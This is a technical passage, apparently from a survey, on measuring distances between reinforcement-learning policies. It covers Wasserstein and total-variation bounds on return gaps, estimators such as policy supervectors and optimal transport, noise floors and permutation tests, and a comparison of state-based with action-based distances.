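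Fu and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant features can make their approach fail, and that action-based measures and measures without a ground metric do not solve the problem either. They also added random noise features to the record of a simulated football game, as many as there were real features. Their algorithm for training diverse policies still found three distinct strategies among four policies, the same as without the noise. This is encouraging, but random noise is the easier case because it has the same distribution for every agent. The experiment does not test irrelevant features that the agents can influence.

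The choice of coordinates also matters, because the agent may not be able to travel in a straight line between two states. Suppose a wall separates the corridors at heights 0 and 1, and its only gap is 20 squares along from where the two agents stand. The agents are then 41 steps apart. If an open shaft connects the corridors at heights 1 and 10, the agents there are only 9 steps apart. Measuring distance in steps therefore reverses the ranking in the corridor example. Both metrics are valid, since straight-line distance describes where the agents are and step distance describes how hard it would be to get from one place to the other.

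With camera images, the ground metric can fail completely to show how far apart two different states are. Suppose each state is a black image in which a single white pixel marks the agent's position. Two images with the white pixel in different places differ in exactly two pixels, so their Euclidean distance is always √2, whether the agent has moved by one square or by ten. The Wasserstein distance is then total variation multiplied by √2, and it equals √2 for all three pairs in the corridor example. Real images are less extreme, but the distance between them may still depend more on lighting and background than on what the agent is doing.

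The usual remedy is to train a neural network to convert each state into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure distances between the embeddings. In one method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the squared distance between two embeddings estimates how many steps an agent needs to get from one state to the other. This approximates the walking distance in the example with the wall and is less sensitive to noise in the original states. However, the result depends on the data and objective used to train the network. Zhu and colleagues warn that performance may suffer if the states later differ from those seen in training, even when the network stays fixed. This is a serious risk when comparing agents, because an unusual agent is the most likely to visit unfamiliar states.

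Two agents may not have comparable states, for example because they have different bodies or sensors. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance can still compare them, because it needs a metric within each agent's state space but none between the two spaces. It uses the transport plan that best preserves distances, so that states close together for one agent correspond to states close together for the other. However, it cannot distinguish mirror images. If the start state in the two-room example is equally far from both rooms, the distance between the left-going and right-going agents is zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend using it only when no sensible shared metric exists.

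There is still no general procedure for choosing the metric. Zhu and colleagues prefer distances based on physics or the task's goal where these are available, and learned embeddings for images. They also report that, across a broad set of imitation tasks, simpler methods that score states by how near they are to an expert's can match methods that compute full transport plans. Good features may therefore explain much of the performance attributed to transport. As of October 2026, they list the lack of controlled experiments separating the effects of features and transport as an open problem.

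### Behavioural embeddings

*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) makes the choice of features an explicit part of the method. The designer chooses a behavioural embedding map, a function that turns a whole trajectory into a summary, such as the final state, the list of all actions, or the total reward. Each episode gives one summary, so running a policy many times produces a distribution of summaries. The designer also chooses a function that measures the difference between two summaries. The distance between two policies is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of summaries, calculated using this function.

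If the summary is the total reward, the method compares the full distributions of returns, so it can distinguish an agent whose scores fall into two clusters from one that always scores close to the average.

The summary can also list how many times the agent visited each state. The cost is then the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the resulting distance is at least as large as the absolute difference in the average number of visits, summed over all states. For episodes of fixed length, that sum equals the total variation distance between the two visitation distributions multiplied by twice the number of steps.

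The distance can be larger because the summaries keep episodes separate. Suppose a door connects the two rooms and every episode lasts ten steps, all spent in the rooms. One agent tosses a coin to choose a room and spends all ten steps there, while another always spends five steps in each. Both spend half their time in each room on average, so their visitation distributions are identical. But the first agent's list is either (10, 0) or (0, 10), while the second agent's is always (5, 5). Each of the first agent's lists differs from (5, 5) by 10 visits, so the distance is 10.

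KL divergence is a poor fit for this scheme because it requires the probability of each summary. Many trajectories can have the same summary, so that probability is a total over all of them, which is usually impossible to calculate. A Wasserstein distance needs only a sample of summaries and a measure of how far apart any two summaries are.

The designer of a behavioural embedding still has to judge which summary of behaviour to use. In one demonstration, Pacchiano and colleagues trained two particles to each reach one of two goals on a plane, while pushing their policies apart. They summarised each particle's behaviour by its average horizontal displacement. This works well for goals to the left and right, but two particles that differed only in their vertical movement would have a distance of zero. For their main experiments, they deliberately used simple summaries that were already common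 in the literature, so their results do not identify a summary that works for every task. The advantage of the scheme is that the designer has to state the choice openly, whereas using Euclidean distance on raw states leaves it to a default.

### How the distances limit the return gap

Both total variation and Wasserstein have an exact connection with returns, because the return is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure. For two agents with occupancy measures ρ and ρ′ and average returns J and J′,

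J − J′ = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ,ₐ (ρ(s, a) − ρ′(s, a)) r(s, a).

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some pairs of state and action take up more of the first agent's time, and others take up more of the second agent's. Both measures add up to 1, so the first agent's total surplus on its favoured pairs equals the second agent's total surplus on the rest, and each of these totals is TV(ρ, ρ′). The reward function that favours the first agent most gives 1 for each of its favoured pairs and 0 for everything else. The sum is then exactly TV(ρ, ρ′), and no other reward function between 0 and 1 can make it larger. Therefore

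|J − J′| ≤ TV(ρ, ρ′)/(1 − γ).

If rewards range from a to b instead, the right-hand side is b − a times as large. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return gap is at most the total variation times the highest possible return. In the two-room example, TV is 0.9 and the effective horizon is 10, so the gap is at most 9. It reaches 9 when the left room gives a reward of 1 and the right room gives none.

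The inequality for Wasserstein covers rewards that change smoothly. A reward function is L-Lipschitz if the rewards for two pairs of state and action never differ by more than L times the distance between the pairs. A transport plan from ρ to ρ′ matches each bit of the first agent's time with a bit of the second agent's, and the rewards on the two sides of a match differ by at most L times the distance moved. Adding this up over the cheapest plan gives

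|J − J′| ≤ L/(1 − γ) × W(ρ, ρ′).

Nkhumise and colleagues use this inequality with a ground metric that adds the distance between the states to the distance between the actions. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, some L-Lipschitz reward function makes the two sides equal, so the inequality again cannot be tightened. The Wasserstein distance is thus proportional to the largest return gap over all rewards that change no faster than L, just as total variation is proportional to the largest gap over all rewards within a fixed range.

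For the corridor agents from the start of this section, episodes last ten steps without discounting, so 10 replaces 1/(1 − γ). The reward depends only on the square and changes by at most 1 from one square to the next, so L is 1. With W at 0.1, their returns can differ by at most 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the actual difference. Changing units does not affect this limit, because W and L change by opposite factors. If the squares are a centimetre wide and positions are recorded in metres, W becomes a hundred times smaller and L a hundred times larger.

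If the reward jumps in a continuous space, however, no finite L exists and the Wasserstein inequality doesn't limit the gap in returns. In the auction where a bid of 5.01 wins and one of 4.99 loses, the bids differ by only 0.02 but the returns differ by the full value of winning. Total variation still limits the gap, but not usefully, because it is at its maximum for any two agents that never make the same bid.

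Both inequalities hold in only one direction. Rearranging the first gives TV(ρ, ρ′) ≥ (1 − γ) × |J − J′|, so a large return gap guarantees a large distance, and a small distance guarantees a small return gap. But a large distance can come with either a small or a large return gap, depending on the reward function. For example, when both rooms give a reward of 1 per step, the left-going and right-going agents have a return gap of zero and a total variation distance of 0.9.

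The limits also require occupancy measures if the reward depends on actions. The state-based distance between the two agents in the left room is zero, even though one always presses "left" and the other presses it only once. If each press of "left" gives a reward of 1, their returns are 10 and 1. The total variation distance between their occupancy measures is 0.9, which limits the difference in returns to 9, which is exactly how much they differ.

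## How is the distance estimated from recorded episodes?

All these formulas require both visitation distributions. One can calculate these distributions by hand for the two rooms, but not for a neural network that controls a simulated robot. Researchers instead run each agent, record the states it visits, and estimate the distance from the recordings.

### From episodes to a distance matrix

Kanervisto and colleagues run each policy for a set number of episodes and store every state in a dataset for that policy. They turn each dataset into a fixed-size description, such as a table of visit counts, and compute a distance between each pair of descriptions. For N policies, this gives a symmetric N × N matrix with zeros on the diagonal. Their main experiment used 100 checkpoints from each training run and 200 episodes per checkpoint, so each matrix contains distances for 4,950 pairs of checkpoints.

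Pooling all the states gives every step the same weight, so long episodes count for more than short ones. If a walker falls after 100 steps in half its episodes and lasts 1,000 steps in the rest, 91% of the pooled states come from the episodes without a fall. Dividing the weight of each state by the length of its episode makes every episode count equally.

One estimates the discounted distribution by giving the state at step t the weight γᵗ and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. If the recording stops before the task ends, the estimate omits the later steps. With γ at 0.99, those steps hold 37% of the distribution's weight if the recording stops after 100 steps, but 0.004% if it stops after 1,000. Nkhumise and colleagues prove that the resulting error in a Wasserstein distance is at most this missing share times the largest distance between any two state-action pairs.

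### Four simpler estimators

Kanervisto and colleagues compared their own method with four baselines. The most direct one divides the range of each state variable into ten equal bins, counts the visits to each cell, and computes the total variation distance. The simulated pendulum has three state variables, which makes 1,000 cells. BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, has 24 and therefore 10²⁴ cells, and the program ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB. Storing only the visited cells would solve the memory problem, but with so many cells, even two recordings of the same policy may have few in common. The estimate would then be close to 1 for any pair of policies.

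The second baseline fits a single Gaussian to each policy's states and adds the KL divergences in both directions. This is fast because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. In one dimension, if both Gaussians have variance σ², the sum is the squared difference between their means divided by σ². But a Gaussian has only one peak, so this baseline can't distinguish an agent that spends half its time at height −1 and half at height 1 from one whose heights are spread smoothly around 0 with the same variance. Both agents have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance between them is zero.

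Another baseline trains one neural network per policy, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state came from that policy rather than from any of the others. If the discriminator is perfect, D/(1 − D) is that policy's share of the visits to the state divided by the other policies' share. To compare policies A and B, one averages the inverse of A's ratio over B's states, averages the inverse of B's ratio over A's states, and adds the two averages. The sum is large if each policy often goes where the other rarely does. For 100 checkpoints, this method needs 100 networks, while training one per pair would need 4,950. The disadvantage is that the distance between two policies depends on which other policies are in the set.

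The last baseline, a trajectory encoder, is the only one that uses the order of the states. A recurrent neural network compresses each episode into a code of 256 numbers, and a second network uses this code and the current state to predict the next state. The method then fits a Gaussian to the codes from each policy's episodes, as before. The BipedalWalker experiments alone took four days on a four-core machine. Another drawback is that the second network may predict well enough from the current state alone, in which case the codes would contain little information about the policy.

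### Policy supervectors

Kanervisto and colleagues' own method comes from speaker recognition, where engineers compare voices using recordings of different lengths. It describes the states with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussians called components. A mixture can have many peaks, but the KL divergence between two mixtures has no exact formula. Separate mixtures for each policy would also have no natural way to match their components. The method therefore fits one mixture for all the policies and then moves its components to suit each policy.

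The first step is to pool the states of all the policies and fit a shared mixture of K components. Component k has a weight wₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ. The weights sum to 1. Kanervisto and colleagues used 64 components with diagonal covariance matrices, so each component has a separate variance for every state variable and no correlations between the variables.

Next, each state s of a policy is shared out among the components in proportion to how well they explain it:

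p(k | s) = wₖ N(s; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σₗ wₗ N(s; μₗ, Σₗ),

where N is the Gaussian density. Adding these fractions over all of the policy's states gives nₖ, the number of states that belong to component k. The average of the states, weighted by the same fractions, is Eₖ. This is where the policy tends to be when it is in that component's region.

The mean then moves from its shared position towards Eₖ:

αₖ = nₖ/(nₖ + r),

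μ̂ₖ = αₖEₖ + (1 − αₖ)μₖ.

The relevance factor r, which Kanervisto and colleagues set to 16, controls how much data is needed to move the mean. If the region contains 16 states, the mean moves halfway toward the average of those states, and if it contains none, the mean doesn't move. The policy supervector is the list of all the adapted means. For BipedalWalker it has 64 × 24 = 1,536 numbers, regardless of how many episodes were used.

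The distance between policies i and j is

D(i, j) = ½ Σₖ wₖ (μ̂ₖⁱ − μ̂ₖʲ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (μ̂ₖⁱ − μ̂ₖʲ).

With diagonal covariances, D is half the weighted sum, over components, of the squared differences between matching means, with each difference scaled by the variance of its state variable. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, half the scaled squared difference is exactly their KL divergence. The KL divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between matching components, so D is an upper bound on it. D is the same in both directions.

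For example, suppose a component has mean 0, variance 1 and weight 0.5. Policy A has 48 states in it, with an average of 2, so α is 48/64 = 0.75 and the adapted mean is 1.5. Policy B has 16 states in it, with an average of −2, so α is 16/32 = 0.5 and the adapted mean is −1. The adapted means differ by 2.5, so the component contributes ½ × 0.5 × 2.5² ≈ 1.56 to the distance.

The result depends on the amount of data. If both policies play a hundred times as many episodes and behave the same way, the adapted means become 1.99 and −1.98, and the contribution rises to 3.95. Comparing supervectors therefore requires about the same amount of data from every policy, and distances from a small experiment are not on the same scale as those from a large one.

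D is also a squared quantity, so it can violate the triangle inequality. If three policies have adapted means of 0, 1 and 2 in this component, the neighbouring pairs are 0.25 apart but the outer pair is 1 apart. The square root of D is an ordinary Euclidean distance between rescaled supervectors, so it satisfies the inequality.

### Where supervectors can fail

The method adapts only the mixture's means, and the formulas imply that it can miss large differences in how policies divide their time, though Kanervisto and colleagues do not report testing this. For example, suppose the states form two well-separated regions, with one component of the shared mixture in each. Policy A spends 90% of its time in the left region and 10% in the right, and policy B does the opposite. The method could miss this difference if the two policies' states have the same average within each region.

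If these are the only two policies, the shared mean in each region already equals that average, so moving it towards the average has no effect for any α. The two supervectors are therefore identical and D is zero, although the total variation distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. The counts nₖ differ between the policies, but they affect the distance only through α.

The same reasoning applies if a policy never enters a region, because its mean there stays at the shared value. In the two-room example, only the left-going agent visits the left room, so the shared component there fits that agent's states exactly, and neither agent moves it. With one component for each place, the supervector distance between the left-going and right-going agents is zero, although their total variation distance is 0.9.

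Other policies in the pool can make the difference visible, but only slightly. Suppose they pull both shared means one standard deviation away from where the states of policies A and B lie, each component has a weight of 0.5, and A and B have 1,000 states each. In the left region α is 0.98 for A and 0.86 for B, so their adapted means differ by 0.12 standard deviations. Together, the two regions contribute about 0.007 to the distance. More data shrinks the difference, because both values of α approach 1. With a hundred times as many states, the adapted means differ by only 0.0014 standard deviations.

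A coarser mixture can detect the difference better. If the regions are at positions 0 and 1 and a single component covers both, the adapted means are close to 0.1 and 0.9 when there is plenty of data. The pooled variance is 0.25, so D is about ½ × 0.8²/0.25 = 1.28. Whether the difference shows up therefore depends on how the components divide the space. With 64 components in 24 dimensions, many probably cover a wide range of states, which may be why the method still separates policies in practice.

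Kanervisto and colleagues mention that one could also adapt the weights and covariances, but they kept these fixed to use the simple formula for D. A quick check is to divide each nₖ by the policy's total number of states and compute the total variation distance between the resulting shares. This gives 0.8 in the example with two regions.

### Optimal transport between two datasets

A Wasserstein distance can be estimated directly from the recorded states, without a model of their distributions. If the first dataset has n states and the second has m, each state in the first gets probability 1/n and each state in the second gets 1/m. The ground metric gives an n × m table of distances between them. A linear-programming solver then finds the transport plan with the smallest total distance, weighted by the probability moved.

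Nkhumise and colleagues do this with state-action pairs, using the *optimal transport dataset distance*, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi developed to compare labelled datasets such as collections of images. Labels from two unrelated datasets have no obvious distance between them, so the method represents each label by the distribution of examples that carry it and uses the Wasserstein distance between these distributions as the distance between the labels. The total distance used to match two labelled examples is the distance between the examples plus the distance between their labels.

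For a policy, the states are the examples and the actions are the labels, so two actions are close if the agents use them in similar states. This can give a different answer from a metric that compares the actions directly. In the earlier example, one agent always presses "left", and the other presses "left" once and "right" from then on. Suppose the start state is a distance L from the left room. The first agent presses "left" in the start state 10% of the time and in the room 90% of the time. The second agent presses "right" only in the room, so its "right" is 0.1L from the first agent's "left". It presses "left" only in the start state, so its "left" is 0.9L from the first agent's "left". Weighting these distances by how often the second agent presses each button gives a total distance of 0.1 × 0.9L + 0.9 × 0.1L = 0.18L. If the buttons instead had a fixed distance of 1 between them, the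 Wasserstein distance would be 0.9.

The main practical problem is the number of states. A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps give 100,000 states per policy, so the table of distances for one pair of policies has ten billion entries, or 80 GB at eight bytes each. Zhu and colleagues report that standard exact solvers take time proportional to N³ log N for N states per dataset, so doubling the data takes over eight times as long. To reduce the number of states, one can keep a random subset or merge those that fall into the same cell. Nkhumise and colleagues used merging for Mountain Car, a task with continuous states and actions, with ten bins for states and four for actions.

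Approximate methods are another option. Sinkhorn's algorithm adds a penalty that favours plans which spread probability over many destinations, and this makes the problem solvable by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table. Each round takes time proportional to N². But the penalty also means that the distance from a dataset to itself is generally not zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

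S(p, q) = W(p, q) − ½W(p, p) − ½W(q, q),

where W is the penalised cost. The correction applies to a dataset compared with itself. Two different recordings of one policy will still be some distance apart.

The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects all the states onto a line, where finding the best plan only requires sorting, and averages the result over many random lines. It is fast to compute even in high dimensions, but it measures a different quantity from the Wasserstein distance. If two agents' states differ only by a shift of 1 along one of 24 axes, the Wasserstein distance is 1, while the average over all lines is about 0.16.

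### The noise floor

Two recordings of the same policy almost always differ in the states they contain, unless the policy, the environment and the starting state are all deterministic. Since a distance can't be negative, these chance differences don't cancel out, and the average estimate, called the noise floor, is above zero even though the true distance is zero.

If two samples of n independent states come from the same policy, and that policy spends equal time in each of K cells, the true total variation distance is zero. The estimated distance, however, averages about 0.56 × √((K − 1)/n) when n is much larger than K. With 100 cells and 1,000 states per sample, this is 0.18, so an estimate of 0.18 between two policies under these conditions would be no evidence that they differ.

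Measuring the noise floor requires recording twice as many episodes from a policy as the comparison uses, splitting them at random into two halves, and computing the distance between the halves in exactly the same way as between policies. Repeating this with many random splits gives the range of distances to expect by chance. Each half must be as large as the datasets in the real comparison, because smaller samples have a higher floor. It is best to measure the floor for both policies, because the more erratic one usually has the higher floor. The diagonal of the distance matrix does not show the noise floor, because each entry there compares a dataset with itself.

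Subtracting the noise floor does not correct an estimated distance, because when the true distance is large, chance differences raise the estimate about as often as they lower it, and little or no correction is needed. Squared MMD, however, has an unbiased estimator. When averaging the similarity between states of one policy, it uses only pairs from different episodes, so the two states in each pair are independent. If all episodes have the same length, the estimate for two recordings of one policy averages zero, and individual estimates may be negative.

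Small errors in estimated distances can add up when many distances are summed. Nkhumise and colleagues measured the length of a policy's path during training by summing the Wasserstein distances between successive versions, then divided this length by the distance between the first and last versions. For SAC in a five-by-five grid with random transitions, the ratio was 849 when they recorded one episode per version, 619 with three, 445 with six and 428 with nine. They concluded that the estimates become less noisy from about six episodes. But in another experiment with 500 episodes per version, the ratio was 98, so most of the earlier path length was probably noise.

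The number of episodes also affected which algorithm appeared to take the most direct path. SAC and DQN update the policy after every step, while the other two algorithms, PSRL and UCRL2, update it once per episode.

| Algorithm | Updates before convergence (six-episode experiment) | Path ratio, 6 episodes per version | Path ratio, 500 episodes per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL | 76 | 55 | 73 |
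| UCRL2 | 268 | 198 | 293 |
| DQN | 1,651 | 458 | 104 |
| SAC | 2,963 | 445 | 98 |

UCRL2 had the second-lowest ratio with six episodes and by far the highest with 500. SAC and DQN make many small updates, and each one adds a little noise to the path. The fall in their ratios is too large to ignore, although the experiments also differ in other ways, such as the 500-episode figures coming from 10 training runs per algorithm instead of 40.

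Nkhumise and colleagues also used the rewards to check their estimates. The average reward per step computed from an estimated occupancy measure should match the reward the agent actually earns per step. The two differed by up to about 40% with 10 episodes per policy, and by up to 3.5% with 500. This check takes little computation, but it can only detect errors that affect the reward.

To test how stable the estimators are, Kanervisto and colleagues drew three random subsets of each size (10, 25, 50 and 100 episodes) from the 200 episodes for each checkpoint, then compared the resulting distance matrices. Supervectors gave fairly stable results even with few episodes, while the single Gaussian and the discriminators needed many to become stable. Part of the supervectors' stability comes from the relevance factor, which keeps the means near their shared positions when data is scarce. Kanervisto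 and colleagues also chose 64 components because that number gave the most stable results overall in the same experiments, which somewhat favours supervectors in the comparison. Two random subsets of 100 from the same 200 episodes share 50 on average, so the test understates how much the distances would vary between fresh recordings.

### High dimensions

For Wasserstein distances, the noise floor may fall very slowly as the sample grows. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that, in three or more dimensions, the distance between a d-dimensional distribution and a sample of n independent points from it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). The rate is n^(−1/2) in one dimension and almost as fast in two, according to a theorem by Fournier and Guillin that *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025)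 restates. The noise floor is at most twice this distance, because the distance between two samples is at most the sum of their distances from the true distribution.

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) explains the slow rate by drawing a ball of radius ε around each sample point. The number of balls needed to cover the distribution grows as ε^(−d). With too few points, some probability lies outside all the balls and must move at least ε to reach a sample point. So halving the typical gap between points takes 2ᵈ times as many points.

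| Environment | Numbers per state | Cells with ten bins each | Data needed to halve the Wasserstein error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 1,000 | 8 times as much |
| CartPole | 4 | 10,000 | 16 times |
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 million | 64 times |
| LunarLander | 8 | 100 million | 256 times |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 10²⁴ | 17 million times |

The last column is a worst case, because how fast the noise floor falls depends on the dimension of the region the agent fills, which can be lower than that of the whole space. The pendulum's three numbers are the sine and cosine of its angle and its speed of rotation, so only two of them can vary freely. A robot that repeats the same stride may stay close to a closed loop in its 24-dimensional space, in which case its noise floor would fall much faster.

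Nkhumise and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes in any dimension. But for more than two dimensions, the bound also contains the number of possible state-action pairs raised to the power ½ − 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 10²⁴ state-action pairs in 24 dimensions, this factor is 10¹¹, so the bound is useless for any realistic number of episodes. It is still informative for a small grid.

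Estimates of some other distances converge faster. *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) contrasts the Wasserstein distance with MMD, whose estimates avoid this curse of dimensionality. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies rates for the sliced distance that do not depend on dimension, including for samples from Markov processes, where successive states are related. How easily two policies can be told apart depends on the size of the distance relative to its own noise floor. A faster rate alone does not guarantee that they are easier to tell apart, because the true distance may shrink too, as the sliced distance does in the example with 24 axes.

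### Correlated states

These rates mostly assume independent states, but a robot's posture at one step is almost the same as at the next. If the correlation between two readings is multiplied by φ for each step between them, an average over n successive readings is about as precise as one over n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent readings. With φ at 0.99, an episode of 1,000 steps gives about the same precision as five independent states.

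In some cases, a whole episode provides only one independent observation. Suppose the coin-tossing agent in the two-room example plays ten episodes of 1,000 steps. The recording contains 10,000 states but only ten coin tosses. Two such recordings are 0.18 apart on average in total variation, while the formula for independent states would give about 0.006. Only more episodes would lower the noise floor, because longer episodes add no coin tosses.

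The number of episodes is therefore the safer measure of sample size. In their proof, Nkhumise and colleagues compare the states at each step across episodes. These states are independent, and the resulting bound depends on the number of episodes.

### A permutation test on whole episodes

A permutation test asks whether the distance between two policies is larger than chance would explain. If the policies behave identically, it makes no difference which of them produced which episode. One can therefore shuffle the episodes between the policies and see what distances result:

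1. Record M episodes from each policy and compute the distance between the two datasets.
2. Pool the 2M episodes, assign M of them at random to each side, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat the second step many times, say 999.
4. Count the shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the p-value.

Suppose each policy plays four episodes of equal length in the two rooms. Policy A spends 90%, 80%, 90% and 70% of its time in the left room, and policy B spends 30%, 40%, 20% and 50%. The averages are 82.5% and 35%, so the total variation distance is 0.475. The eight episodes can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the actual split gives a larger distance than any other. The p-value from checking all the splits is therefore 1/35, or about 0.03. With three episodes per policy there are only ten splits,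 so the p-value can't be below 0.1, however different the policies are.

The shuffle must keep episodes whole, because shuffling individual states would destroy the correlations within episodes and make the chance distances far too small. Two recordings of the coin-tossing agent are typically 0.18 apart, but shuffling their states would give chance distances of about 0.006, so the test would nearly always report a difference even though the agent is the same. If both policies played from the same list of starting states, the episodes come in pairs, and the shuffle should only swap the two episodes within a pair.

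The test works with any of the estimators, but the computing time varies. With supervectors, the shared mixture depends only on the pooled states. Shuffling does not change those states, so only the means need to be adapted again for each shuffle. Discriminators need to be retrained for every shuffle.

A low p-value shows that two policies differ, but not by how much. With enough episodes, even a trivial difference gives a low p-value, so judging its size still requires the distance and its noise floor. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If 100 checkpoints all behaved identically, about 250 of the 4,950 pairs would still have p-values below 0.05. When testing a whole distance matrix, using a stricter threshold or choosing a few pairs in advance reduces these false alarms.

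## Is it better to compare the states agents visit or the actions they choose?

Every estimator in the last section needs fresh episodes from both agents, and every estimate needs a noise floor to compare it with. Comparing actions takes much less work. One takes a list of stored states, computes both policies' action probabilities in each of them, and averages the differences:

D(π, π′) = Σₛ w(s) TV(π(· | s), π′(· | s)).

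Here TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s, and the weights w(s) add up to 1. KL divergence can replace TV. The weights may be equal or may reflect how often one of the agents visits each state, and some objections to action-based distances depend on this choice.

### Four cases in which actions mislead

Kanervisto and colleagues use three small grid worlds to argue against action-based distances. Their action-based distance sums the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities over every open cell, weighting each cell equally. Their state-based distance sums the absolute differences between the policies' shares of visits to each cell.

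One experiment compared two agents with different policies in a grid world that was gradually made more random. With enough randomness, the direction an agent tries to go hardly matters, so both agents wander about in much the same way and the state-based distance shrinks. The action-based distance stays high because the policies have not changed.

In another grid world, which has a doorway, the two policies choose nearly the same actions, so the action-based distance between them is small. But one agent goes through the doorway, while the other reaches the far side only if the environment's randomness moves it there.

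In the last grid world, the agents cannot reach some cells. Their policies differ in all of those cells but nowhere else, so the agents behave identically even though the action-based distance between them is high.

Two of these problems have simple remedies. Weighting each cell by how often the agents visit it removes the unreachable cells from the comparison. Comparing the moves the agents actually make, instead of the moves they attempt, accounts for randomness. Suppose the environment replaces the chosen action with a random one 90% of the time. Two agents that always attempt different moves are 1 apart in attempted moves, but only 0.1 apart in actual moves.

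Neither remedy helps with the doorway problem, and weighting by visits can make it worse, because an agent may spend a single step at the doorway and hundreds beyond it.

Fu and colleagues add an example from a simulated football game, in which one player stands idle at the back of the pitch while the others attack. Changing this player's actions has no effect on the team's play, but it can produce a large action-based distance. If each policy controls the whole team, and the idle player always does one thing under the first policy and another under the second, then the total variation distance between the team's joint actions is 1, the maximum, in every state. This is true even if all the other players act the same. Weighting states by how often the team visits them doesn't reduce the distance, because the team does visit these states.

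Fu and colleagues worried that an algorithm that trains several policies to differ from one another could reach an action-based target just by varying what the idle player does. The resulting games would look the same to a spectator. A designer could change the task's reward to discourage idle actions, but this takes engineering for each new task.

All four cases are constructed, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Kanervisto and colleagues could have tested this in their main comparison of estimators, but they left out action-based distances because they considered them untrustworthy.

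### How a small difference in actions becomes a large one in states

If two agents nearly always choose the same actions, how different can their visits be? A lemma in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets a limit:

TV(d, d′) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) TV(π(· | s), π′(· | s)).

The sum on the right is the action-based distance, weighted by the first agent's visits. (The lemma in the paper has a factor of 2γ/(1 − γ), because it limits the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.)

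One can derive the limit from the equation that splits the share of a state into time spent there at the start and time spent there after arriving from elsewhere. Write this equation for both agents and subtract. The starting terms cancel because both agents start from the same conditions. Any remaining difference has two possible causes:

- The agents act in the same way but come from states that they visit in different proportions. This contributes at most γ × TV(d, d′), because sending two distributions through the same transitions can't move them further apart.
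- The agents come from the same states but act differently there. This contributes at most γ × A, where A is the average action distance.

Therefore TV(d, d′) ≤ γ × TV(d, d′) + γ × A. Subtracting γ × TV(d, d′) from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

The two-room example reaches this limit exactly. Suppose the left-going and right-going agents act the same once inside a room. They then disagree only in the start state, where the total variation distance between their actions is 1. With a discount of 0.9, the start state has a share of 0.1, so A is 0.1. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9, so the limit is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which equals the distance between their visitation distributions. So no smaller factor works for every environment with this discount.

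With a discount of 0.99, the start state's share falls to 0.01 and the factor rises to 99. The average action distance is ten times smaller, but the distance between the visitation distributions has risen from 0.9 to 0.99, which is a numerical example of the doorway problem. At this discount, an average action distance of just over 0.01 makes the limit exceed 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

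Two agents with a small enough action distance always visit similar states, but agents with a large action distance may visit similar states or different ones. The agents that press different buttons inside the left room have an action distance of 0.9 and a state-based distance of zero, and the idle footballer example gives a similar result.

### What makes actions convenient

Once a set of states has been collected, comparing the actions two policies choose in them requires no more episodes. This is useful when episodes are slow or when running an unfamiliar policy could damage a robot. If the policies are neural networks that output action probabilities, the comparison on those states is also exact, so a policy's distance from itself is zero rather than a small positive number caused by sampling noise. The average distance still depends on which states are in the set.

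Comparing actions also makes sense when the question is how one agent responds to two versions of the same situation. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) train agents that act on camera images. They want an agent to make the same decision when irrelevant parts of the image change, so they penalise the KL divergence between its action probabilities for the original image and for an altered copy. Both images represent the same underlying state, so comparing visited states would not directly show whether the agent responds to them in the same way.

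### From actions to whole trajectories

A mathematical argument also favors comparing actions. The KL divergence between two policies' actions, averaged over the states that one policy visits, gives the KL divergence between their whole trajectories. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this to explain how several imitation-learning methods are related.

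For an episode of H steps, the probability of a trajectory τ under policy π is

Pr(τ) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Under another policy π′ in the same environment, μ and P are the same and only the action probabilities change. When one divides the first probability by the second, the starting and transition probabilities cancel. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over steps:

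log(Pr(τ)/Pr′(τ)) = Σₜ log(π(aₜ | sₜ)/π′(aₜ | sₜ)).

KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the first policy's trajectories. At each step, averaging over the action gives the KL divergence between the two policies' actions in the current state. Averaging over the states and adding up the steps then gives

KL(trajectories) = H × Σₛ d(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π′(· | s)),

where d is the first policy's undiscounted visitation distribution.

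Calculating this doesn't require the transition probabilities. The environment still affects the result, because it helps determine which states the first policy visits. The identity therefore holds only if the states come from running that policy, not from an arbitrary stored set.

### Why the divergence between states can't be larger

A visitation distribution contains less information than the trajectories that produce it. If an observer picks one step of a trajectory at random and keeps only the state at that step, that state follows the undiscounted visitation distribution. The observer uses the same procedure for both agents, so the state can't give more evidence about which agent produced it than the whole trajectory did.

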